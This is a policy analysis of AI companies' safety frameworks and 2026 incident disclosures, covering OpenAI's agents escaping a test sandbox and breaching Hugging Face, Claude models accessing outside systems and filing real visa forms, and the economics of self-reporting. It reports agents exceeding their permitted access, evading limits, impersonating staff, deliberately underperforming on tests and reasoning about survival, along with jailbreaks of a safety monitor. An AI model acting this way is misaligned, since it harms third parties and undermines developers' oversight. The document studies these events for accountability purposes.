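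The dispute is about one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For a model with High cybersecurity capability, the required safeguards include protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", and the safeguards column adds no further condition. In the next column, which describes the danger, OpenAI mentions models that could get round its monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

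OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that it had "recently realized" that this wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, which it did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53, and that internal experts had confirmed its test results on the model's autonomy.

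OpenAI's position has some merit. In another table of the framework, it asks for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model has both long-range autonomy and High capability in a dangerous area, so it did link the two elsewhere. It also treated the model as High only as a precaution, explaining in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it had no definitive evidence the model had reached that level.

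But most people who read the disputed row would expect the safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, and its author had no stake in a dispute that was still ten months away. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, also thought the wording was clear. (Encode's president was one of the seven reviewers for the AI Safety Index, so the two are not wholly separate critics.)

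Even on OpenAI's reading, its defence depends on the model's long-range autonomy, which it could not measure well. OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes. It also described signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in hacking exercises, and reported that US government testers saw the model still making new findings after tens of hours of work. OpenAI conceded that its monitoring of internal use would not have been adequate for a formal report on those risks.

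California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation. On the text alone, the critics have the better argument. OpenAI could say the wording was ambiguous because it had included a condition in one column but not in the next. No independent body could settle the question before the model's release.

There is good evidence that vagueness of this kind is common, although it takes a dispute like this one to show how much a particular phrase matters. The two scorers in Wang and colleagues' study disagreed on about a quarter of their scores, and a main cause was the loose wording of the White House commitments. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained that even the newer, fuller frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds or a clear account of who decides.

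### Promises that companies rewrote

A company can also get out of a clear commitment by changing it. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to commit the company to pause if a model reached a dangerous capability before the right safeguards were in place. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result.

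Karnofsky's explanation is a serious defence of the change. If a promise to pause gives staff a reason to conclude that no pause is due, dropping the promise may lead them to report test results more honestly. But the explanation also gives some reason to doubt the results Anthropic published while the promise was in force.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some companies had made their pledges depend on what rivals do. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, for example, Fortune (2025) reported that it would now consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. It had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework, saying it would handle that risk in other ways,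 such as by restricting the use of its tools in political campaigns. These changes are hard to reconcile with the companies' promise in Seoul to respect limits on risk, although each company sets its own limits.

OpenAI's revised framework still contained one strict rule. If a model reached "Critical" capability in cybersecurity, roughly the ability to break into many well-protected systems without human guidance, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. In July 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems, critics told Fortune (2026) that this model seemed to have reached the Critical level already. OpenAI said in August that it had assessed its previous models as High but could not rule out Critical capability in a forthcoming one, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports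 that OpenAI slowed Astra's development and paused the internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

Eleven days later, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023 (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level.

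Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on whether those security requirements were the safeguards it had promised to specify first. If they were, work that met them could continue; otherwise, the promise required OpenAI to halt, and it only slowed down. OpenAI itself decided whether the requirements counted. It had good reason to update a document whose main plan for a Critical model was to stop until someone devised a better plan. But it began the rewrite just as the old rule became burdensome, and outsiders can't tell which consideration weighed more.

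xAI's framework contained a more precise rule than most. Its first version, in February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders, and the fuller one came in August, six months after the deadline agreed in Seoul. In it xAI undertook not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, according to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher answers that a dishonest model is arguably more dangerous when it acts on a user's behalf, as coding models do. Of all these cases, this is the plainest breach, and it is plain only because xAI had committed itself to a number.

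Companies have also begun to separate their legal promises from their voluntary ones. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a second framework to satisfy the law, which Gallagher describes as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI (2026) published a similar document in May and said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach and included practices beyond what the law requires. If a company keeps its detailed promises in a voluntary document and files a separate one with the state, the state may be able to enforce only the weaker promises.

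When companies rewrite their own rules, they publish the new versions, so nobody disputes that the rules changed. People disagree about why the companies changed them and whether a particular change made anyone less safe.

### Has anyone shown a report to be false?

Google came closest to making a false statement in these cases. On 12 February 2026 it released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated version scored 84.6% on a benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its framework, Google promises new risk evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about them, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that it had done further evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

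A week after the release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers from the timing and the jump in the score that Deep Think had been running on this model all along. If so, Google's first answer was wrong, but outsiders have no way to confirm the inference.

OpenAI's introduction to the GPT-5.3-Codex system card was at worst misleading. The company wrote there that it was "activating the associated safeguards". Gallagher points out that OpenAI acknowledged only on page 29 that its measures might seem to fall short of the framework. Someone who read just the introduction would have come away with the wrong idea, but OpenAI corrected it in the same document.

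None of these studies or cases proves that a company published a false test result, but that is only weak evidence that companies' figures are true. Wang and colleagues, like Wan and colleagues, gave points for disclosing information whether or not it was correct, and the Midas Project compares public statements with one another. To catch an invented or altered score, an outsider would normally need the raw results or a chance to repeat the test.

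### Who decides what counts as safe?

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that voluntary commitments have a deeper flaw than any single broken promise, because the companies themselves define safety, measure whether they have achieved it and interpret the results. When a company announces that its model is safe enough, outsiders therefore learn mainly that the company is satisfied with its own work.

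Rost compared six ways of governing AI and other technologies, from courts' use of sentencing software to nuclear inspection, and rated each on six requirements drawn from political theory. Voluntary commitments failed four of the six, including accountability, which Rost defines as requiring that outsiders can see what a company does, make it explain itself and impose consequences. American regulation of AI medical devices got the top rating for accountability, even though it relies heavily on manufacturers' own reports once a device is on sale. This seems to be mainly because the regulator can order a recall. Rost made all the ratings alone, and concedes that six cases cannot show whether the commitments fail because advanced AI is hard to evaluate or because they are voluntary.

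OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex system card includes several embarrassing results, which the company would have had little reason to publish if it completely controlled every step of the process. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found that the model sometimes deliberately did badly on tests and occasionally reasoned about "optimizing for survival". Testers also spent 1,375 hours trying to defeat the monitor that is supposed to block dangerous hacking requests. They found six universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get round a safeguard on every sample request. The UK's AI Security Institute developed its own in about ten hours, and it succeeded on 78% of a set of forbidden requests when allowed up to 200 attempts at each.

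Other unflattering disclosures followed. In August 2026, OpenAI revealed a two-week pause in some of its training in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It also acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools.

Some of these disclosures are better evidence of candour than others. The Critical rating delayed Astra, but it also showed potential customers that OpenAI had built an exceptionally capable model. The admission about monitoring came after a break-in at another company had already drawn attention to the problem. The jailbreak results are stronger evidence, because they make the product look worse and the public would probably not have learned of them otherwise.

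Rost's claim about measurement is therefore too broad, since outsiders did some of the testing and OpenAI published their findings. The argument about interpretation is stronger. OpenAI decided that the six jailbreaks were "not blocking" and that it could fix them later, and it judged the remaining risk "sufficiently minimized". The British institute had got past the safeguards in about ten hours, but it had no say in whether they were good enough for release.

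## What did the AI agent incidents of 2026 show about voluntary disclosure?

Several times in 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into other organisations' computers during developers' tests. Outsiders can check the developers' accounts of these events better than they can check a test score, because the victims sometimes had their own records.

### Who knew about the Hugging Face breach, and when

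In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, several OpenAI models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. The first warning had come in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission, as OpenAI admitted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August. The team had also seen the agent using an improvised message board. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, the security team closed some of the gaps and rebuilt the affected system, and testing resumed. The rebuild happened to erase the message board, which, according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response didn't know existed.

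The agents obtained Hugging Face users' credentials on 10 July and broke into the company's servers the next day. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack and that the company had informed law enforcement but did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring picked up unusual activity inside its own network on 19 July. Its staff linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

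In that first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The later timeline supports this, but the announcement gave no date for the discovery, so a reader could easily have concluded, wrongly, that OpenAI caught the attack in progress. Hugging Face had announced five days earlier that it had caught and contained the attack, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported. OpenAI also left out the May warning and the July outage.

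OpenAI released further details slowly. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that the company had promised a technical report without giving a date, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions. Four days later OpenAI added seven bullet points to its announcement, including one disclosing that the models had also used four accounts on four other services. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted this with the victim's much fuller account. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, 36 days after the first announcement. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations that had examined the models' behaviour with OpenAI's agreement, published their own findings the same day. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) said that the company had missed or failed to act on several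 warning signs.

In September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported that the agents had hijacked Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as May. The timeline in OpenAI's August post has no entry for Hugging Face before 10 July.

On 29 September the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the breach, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to the article, which The Straits Times reprinted as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The employees said that no extra security followed, according to a passage reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face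 incident* (Marcus, 2026). OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the article, reports that he also said the company had slowed some of its research and needed to improve faster.

OpenAI had already admitted much of what the employees were worried about. In the August post, it said that its system for monitoring models' reasoning was not running on these tests. It estimated that the system, in its current form, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI did not mention in the post that anyone had warned executives about monitoring, or explain why the late-May observation had not reached the people who needed it, which it said it was still reviewing.

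### Why California did not require a report

State officials said the breach did not meet the reporting threshold in California's SB 53, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This is possibly because the Act counts loss of control over a model, like the theft of model weights, only if someone is killed or injured. Nobody was, though the event otherwise seems to fit the term "loss of control", since the agents spent days doing things that no human had directed. The damage was also far below the scale of a catastrophic risk.

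The best argument for a mandatory report rests on the clause about models that deceive their developer, which doesn't require harm. OpenAI's models got round its controls in a test meant to measure hacking, not to provoke deception. The state could answer that the agents broke through the controls without deceiving anyone, or that models running with reduced safeguards provide little evidence about catastrophic risk, though a bolder regulator might have read the clause more broadly.

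OpenAI announced the incident two days after its alarm, well within the state's 15-day reporting deadline, so the law would not have sped up the announcement. A legal duty to report would matter more when only the developer knows about an incident.

OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the incident, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief by Zaheed Kara. The notice informed the AI Office, which now has the power to check what companies report. But the EU rules do not require an independent investigation, or require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. METR and Redwood could investigate only because OpenAI agreed.

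### What Anthropic found in its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own tests. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained access to three outside organisations' systems, beginning in April. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the tests connected to the internet.

That search missed a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found it in August while gathering records to share with METR. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. It had apparently made an honest effort in the first search, but it found the missed case only while preparing for an outside review.

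The UK AI Security Institute, a government tester, was the first to disclose another incident publicly. It reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October, alongside an independent report.

On 9 October Anthropic described some less serious behaviour in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data and used link-shortening services to evade limits on what they could fetch. In the best-known case, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American visa form. When the copy failed to load,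 the model found the real State Department site and applied there. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports one application in May and 19 in August. All 20 were incomplete, and the department had processed none of them when the mistake was discovered.

Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the police criticised the delay.

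Anthropic briefed the White House and notified every government agency involved, but it did not name the organisations in its public report. It said they had asked not to be named and that naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems. Both reasons are reasonable, but withholding the names makes it hard for others to test the company's judgement that the real-world impact was minimal.

The State Department and the police each had some of the evidence in these cases, the applications and the tip respectively. But an incomplete form or a baseless tip looks much the same whoever sends it, so probably neither would have traced what it received to a model under test.

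### Two accounts of the same failure

In October the testing firm Trajectory Labs gave some AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group. They tried to break into its database and impersonated its staff by name. Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, but they worked out that it was a copy and went back to the real one twice.

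*Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) says that Trajectory and Epoch both published accounts on 13 November. Trajectory described its own mistakes, including a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch proposed that testers should get informed consent before a test, monitor their agents during it and report fully afterwards. Neely argues that each organisation behaved well because it was certain the other would publish. This is plausible, but he does not quote anyone from either organisation to support it. Epoch is also an unusually capable victim because it studies AI. A small business might not have noticed the agents or worked out what they were.

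| Incident | When it happened | When those responsible noticed | When the public learned | Would someone else have revealed it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | From 10 July | 19 July | 16 July from Hugging Face (6 days); 21 July from OpenAI (11 days) | Yes, though Hugging Face didn't know whose agents they were |
| OpenAI's agents probe Hugging Face | May | Unclear | 17 September (about four months) | Yes, a reporter did |
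| Claude models access three organisations' systems | From April | Late July | 30 July (up to four months) | Probably not |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 accesses a fourth | January | August | 9 September (about eight months) | Perhaps METR, once it had the records |
| Claude files 20 visa applications | May and August | Unclear | 9 October (about five months for the first, six to ten weeks for the rest) | Probably not |
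| Claude sends a false tip to police | July | Late September | 9 October (about three months) | Probably not |
| Trajectory's agents attack Epoch's site | October | Apparently during the tests | 13 November (two to six weeks) | Yes, Epoch published its own account |

Where the dates are known, most of the delay came before the developer noticed the incident. OpenAI went public two days after its alarm, and Anthropic about two weeks after it discovered the false tip. But the April break-ins had gone unnoticed for around three months, and the January one for at least six. A company that is willing to disclose incidents can still do so very late if it doesn't monitor its own tests.

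### Deadlines for telling the public and the government

In September OpenAI pledged to disclose safety incidents within six to twelve days, according to The Business Index's *OpenAI Gives Itself Six Days to Confess AI Safety Failures* (2026), and it disclosed six new incidents at about the same time. Anthropic said it would publish reports on its models' behaviour more often, in addition to its system cards and regular risk reports.

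OpenAI's pledge is stricter than California's 15-day limit and covers events that the state's law does not. But if the deadline runs from when the company identifies an incident, the pledge does not address the months before that. OpenAI also decides what counts as an incident, and can rewrite the pledge as it has rewritten its safety framework. Its less publicised internal changes may matter more, including clearer rules on who must escalate a concern and who can stop a test. When the most severe alerts go off, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If such rules had been in place in May, the team that saw an agent on the internet might have triggered a proper investigation.

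In response to the visa applications, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump had created on 4 October, said developers must immediately disclose unauthorised behaviour by their agents and cooperate with law enforcement. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, quotes the task force as saying this was "not optional". Neither Cross nor Hoefer mentions a statute or penalty behind the demand. At its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force asked Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to design a process for developers to notify federal officials of breaches, hacks and other incidents.

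A day later, three federal agencies (the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the standards institute NIST) published voluntary practices for incidents that occur while developers train and test advanced agents. As Hoefer explains, the agencies define a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. The definition includes incidents that affect nobody outside the company, but excludes those caused mainly by an attacker's instructions, because they are misuse of the agent.

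The practices also cover near misses, which are events that create a foreseeable risk of an incident without becoming one. They set up channels for reporting both incidents and near misses to the three agencies. Developers should preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before they resume work.

The Hugging Face breach would clearly qualify as a control incident, and Hoefer thinks the visa applications look like one too. What OpenAI's staff saw in late May, six weeks before the break-in, might also have qualified. So in late 2026 American developers had to follow California's narrow definition, while the broader federal one was voluntary. Michael's process could bring the two closer, depending on whether it has legal force.

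### GovAI's seven recommendations

Kara's brief for GovAI, an AI governance think tank, has seven recommendations for lawmakers. The 2026 incidents illustrate the gap that each would close.

1. **Include near misses in mandatory reporting.** California's law reaches few events in which nobody gets hurt, so the state could not insist on a report about Hugging Face.
2. **Include incidents during training, testing and internal use.** The break-ins all happened in tests, and a law that looked only at products on sale would miss them.
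3. **Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses.** OpenAI invited METR and Redwood in, but another developer could refuse.
4. **Make it easier to tell whose agent did something.** Hugging Face went to the police without knowing that the attacker was a test at a well-known American company.
5. **Specify which data developers must keep.** OpenAI erased its agents' message board while repairing its systems in July, and had to piece events together from other records. Anthropic could find the January case only because it still had the transcripts.
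6. **Try out safe harbours, which reduce or remove penalties for honest reporting.** At present a frank report can become evidence against its author.
7. **Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and spread the lessons.** OpenAI listed its repairs in August, but no rule obliges an outsider to confirm them. The same partner had built the tests behind all four of Anthropic's break-ins, which is something its other clients would want to know.

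Hoefer explains the need for the sixth recommendation. A useful report covers what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, and a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. Legal action is no longer hypothetical, since California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the breach in November, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

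The first recommendation would be the hardest to put into practice. The first stage of Anthropic's large scan flagged 9.2 million records, which a second stage narrowed to the same four serious cases. Lawmakers would need to set the threshold for a near miss low enough to avoid repeating California's problem, but high enough to avoid overwhelming a small state office with trivial reports. The federal definition is a reasonable place to start because it is based on whether an agent defeated its operator's controls rather than how much damage it did.

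### How much credit do the companies deserve?

These disclosures can be read as good evidence that companies can be candid without being forced to. Anthropic searched its old records although no law required it to, and it disclosed break-ins that it could probably have kept hidden. OpenAI published its agents' own messages and admitted that its staff had missed warnings. It even asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI's announcement also led Anthropic to look for similar cases, which a confidential notice to a regulator might not have done.

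Some observers were more critical. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, told Straight Arrow in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's first statement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Disclosing the escape of a model that can hack a major technology platform does advertise the model's capabilities. But publicity is a less convincing motive for disclosing the visa forms and the false police tip, which just make the product look unreliable.

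In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) credit both companies for disclosing the incidents, but argue that the public knows about them only because the companies chose to tell, and that no independent institution would have discovered them. This is wrong about Hugging Face, which caught the attack and announced it before OpenAI had noticed anything, but it seems right about the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July.

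OpenAI would have taken a considerable risk by staying silent, because by 21 July the police had a complaint and Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to work from. Anthropic faced much less risk of exposure, so its July report is the best evidence of voluntary disclosure among these cases. It is still one company's choice, made in a month when the whole industry was under scrutiny.

The companies also disclosed more about what their models did than about what their managers knew. OpenAI described the agents' behaviour in great detail, but employees had to tell a newspaper before it came out that executives had received warnings about monitoring and gone ahead anyway. A regulator deciding whether a company is fit to run such tests would need to know what its managers knew at least as much as what its models did, and the company has the least reason to volunteer that information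 about its managers.

Nobody outside the industry can say how many similar incidents remain undisclosed. Anthropic's first search for break-ins missed one, and a developer that has reported nothing may not have searched.

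## When do organisations report their own failures truthfully?

A developer that has announced no incidents may have had none, missed some or be hiding them. Economists have a well-known argument that hiding should be rare, even where no law requires disclosure. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller with a box that could hold anything from zero to 100 apples. The seller may stay silent or be vague, but can't lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. With buyers who reason this way, the seller gains nothing by being vague, so the best policy is to state the true number.

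### How silence gives a company away

The same reasoning applies to companies whose AI systems differ in safety. Suppose that, if customers knew how safe each system was, they would pay $90 million for one made by a company called Ash, $60 million for Beech's and $30 million for Cedar's. Each company knows how safe its own system is and can prove it at no cost.

If all three companies stay silent, customers can't tell them apart and offer each the average, $60 million. Ash can get $90 million by publishing its results, so it does. Customers then know that a silent company must be Beech or Cedar, and their offer falls to $45 million. Now Beech does better by publishing too. Only Cedar is still silent, so customers can infer the results it hoped to hide. Economists call this process unravelling.

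Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a more general version. A salesman has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them, but may not misreport them. Buyers assume that whatever he withholds is unfavourable, so his best response is to disclose everything that would affect their decision. Milgrom also had regulators in mind, since a regulated firm chooses what to show them.

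In Grossman's model, a law that compels disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying, because sellers already reveal everything. This is the best theoretical argument for regulating AI companies lightly. If the state punishes false statements about risk, as California now can, companies should disclose their risks without being compelled to, because customers would distrust those that stay silent.

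Grossman also considered products whose quality is too hard to describe or check. The seller can instead guarantee a result that buyers will be able to observe, such as that a car won't break down, and buyers will infer that a seller who offers less than a full guarantee has a worse product. An AI developer could similarly promise to pay for any damage its models cause. But no company can credibly promise to pay for a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth.

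### Why companies can hide things anyway

Both proofs need strong assumptions. Grossman's proof applies to facts that are easy to check, such as the weight of a diamond. He contrasted these with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is hard to verify, mainly because it isn't clear what "best" means. OpenAI's judgement that the remaining risk from GPT-5.3-Codex was "sufficiently minimized" is much like the doctor's claim.

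Milgrom warned that his argument assumes an extreme form of verification, in which buyers can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know". In practice, outsiders often can't tell whether a company has anything to report. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why managers withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't reduce the firm's future earnings. The better-known theory is that investors aren't sure whether the manager has the information.

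In a hypothetical market of 600 companies, 200 are like Ash, 200 like Beech and 200 like Cedar. Half of each group have tested their systems and know how good they are. The rest haven't, so they have nothing to publish. Customers can't tell who has tested.

Tested companies as good as Ash or Beech publish their results. The other 400 companies stay silent. Of these, 300 are untested and worth $60 million on average, and 100 have been tested and know they are worth only $30 million each. Customers can't tell them apart, so they offer every silent company the average, $52.5 million. By staying silent, each bad company gains $22.5 million, while each untested company loses $7.5 million on average. The unravelling therefore stops, even though everyone is rational and nobody has lied.

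If 90% of companies had tested, a silent one would be worth only $37.5 million, and a bad company would gain far less by hiding its results. A rule that only made companies announce which tests they had run could therefore achieve much of what a rule that made them publish the results would. Silence about incidents is harder to interpret, because most companies have nothing serious to report in most months. A company that hides an accident looks like the many others that had none.

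Unravelling can also stop because disclosure is expensive. Suppose publishing costs each of the original three companies $20 million, perhaps because the details help rivals or hackers. Ash still publishes and keeps $70 million. Beech would keep only $40 million, less than the $45 million it gets by staying silent alongside Cedar. This may partly explain why so many companies said so little about how they protect their model weights, although a company with poor security would give the same reason for its silence.

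Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only a few of a salesman's many facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer corrects for this by assuming that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. A newspaper reader who learns one result from a 200-page system card should likewise assume that the other results are no better, but probably doesn't.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether people are as suspicious as the theory requires. In its laboratory game, one player saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a second player or stay silent, but could not lie. The second player guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the first earned more for a higher guess. According to the theory, the first player should show every number except 1, so the second should guess 1 after silence.

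In the experiment, players showed high numbers and withheld low ones. Many guessers weren't suspicious enough when a number was withheld. The players predicted this accurately on average, and those who expected generous guesses withheld more. For example, suppose guessers respond to silence by guessing 2. A player holding a 1 gains a point by hiding it, and a player holding a 2 loses nothing. If both hide their numbers, the average hidden number is 1.5, so the guess is half a point too high.

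The excess trust appeared when guessers did not get repeated feedback about what they had not been told. Readers of AI companies' reports are in roughly the same position, since they may never learn about incidents that a company conceals.

### When confession costs less than silence

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, studied a narrower problem, in which someone has done harm and must decide whether to tell the authorities. Let p be the probability that the authorities would find out anyway, s the penalty for an offender they catch, and r the penalty for one who confesses. Silence costs p × s on average, so a firm that cares only about its average loss confesses when

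r ≤ p × s

If the chance of detection is 20% and the penalty is $10 million, the firm will confess as long as confessing costs no more than $2 million.

A discount of this size doesn't make the offence more attractive, because a firm considering it expects to lose $2 million whether it plans to confess or keep quiet. The authorities save money because they don't have to detect firms that confess. Firms that dislike risk also benefit, since they pay $2 million for certain instead of taking a one-in-five chance of losing $10 million.

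Larger penalty reductions for self-reporting weaken deterrence. If a firm that reported itself faced no penalty, it could break a rule on purpose, keep the profit and then report itself. Regulators can prevent this by limiting leniency to honest mistakes or by making the firm hand over whatever it gained.

Fines are often a small part of what a company stands to lose. The following extension, which is not Kaplow and Shavell's, adds damage to reputation. Let D be the loss of reputation from confessing, and C the loss from being caught after staying silent. The company confesses when

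r + D ≤ p × (s + C)

In a hypothetical case, a company that confesses to a failure pays no fine but loses $50 million in business. If it stays silent and is caught, it pays a $1 million fine, California's maximum for a single violation, and loses $200 million in business. The company then confesses only if the chance of being caught is at least 50 ÷ 201, or about 25%.

| Assumptions, in millions of dollars | Lowest chance of exposure at which the company confesses |
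|---|---|
| r = 0, D = 50, s = 1, C = 200 | 25% |
| Fine raised tenfold (s = 10) | 24% |
| Fine of 3% of turnover for a company with revenue of $20 billion (s = 600) | 6% |
| Half the reputational cost of confessing (D = 25) | 12% |
| Reputation suffers no more from a cover-up than from a confession (C = 50) | 98% |

A tenfold increase in the fine would not change the company's decision. With a 10% chance of exposure, silence costs it $20.1 million on average, far less than the $50 million cost of confessing. Raising the fine from $1 million to $10 million increases the average cost of silence to only $21 million. Raising the chance of exposure to 30% instead increases it to $60.3 million, and the company confesses. In this example, detection matters far more than the fine, although a fine on the European scale would be large enough to make a difference.

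The last row of the table may be the most important for public trust. If people are as angry at a company that admits a failure as at one that hides it, a company has reason to confess only when exposure is almost certain. The public, journalists and customers together determine D and C, and a legislature has little control over either.

The formula explains OpenAI's disclosure in 2026 better than Anthropic's. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach when p was high, as the formula predicts. Anthropic disclosed its own models' break-ins when p was much lower. Perhaps D was low too, because OpenAI had already received the worst publicity. Or Anthropic's managers may have thought disclosure was right regardless of the consequences, a motive the formula doesn't include.

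### Failures that a company doesn't know about

A company has to notice a failure before it can report it, and the formula covers only what happens after the company notices. This is a large omission, because most of the known delay in the 2026 incidents came before the developers realised that anything had gone wrong.

Penalties can even discourage a company from looking for failures. Suppose the company in the example would lose only $60 million if someone exposed a failure it didn't know about, because the public forgives ignorance more readily than a cover-up. With a 10% chance of exposure and no fine, ignorance costs $6 million on average. Once the company knows about the failure, its cheapest option is to stay silent, at $20.1 million. Finding the failure has made it about $14 million worse off, not counting the cost of the search. A company that finds a fault can repair it before it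 causes a worse accident, which is some incentive to look. But a regulator who punishes concealment should also require companies to monitor their systems and keep records, or it will reward companies for avoiding knowledge of their failures.

Self-deception is harder to capture in a formula. The staff at Larch, the invented developer in the virology example, could sincerely believe that refusals count as failures, and so think they had nothing to disclose. Karnofsky described a real version of this risk when he remarked on the pressure at Anthropic to declare that its models lacked dangerous capabilities. Larger penalties could make this worse by giving staff a stronger reason to settle on the convenient interpretation.

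People within a company also know different things. An engineer who sees an agent using the internet without permission may fear a manager more than a regulator, and the manager may prefer not to hear about it. Leniency for the company gives that engineer little reason to report the problem.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

Aviation has the best-known system for getting people to report errors. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

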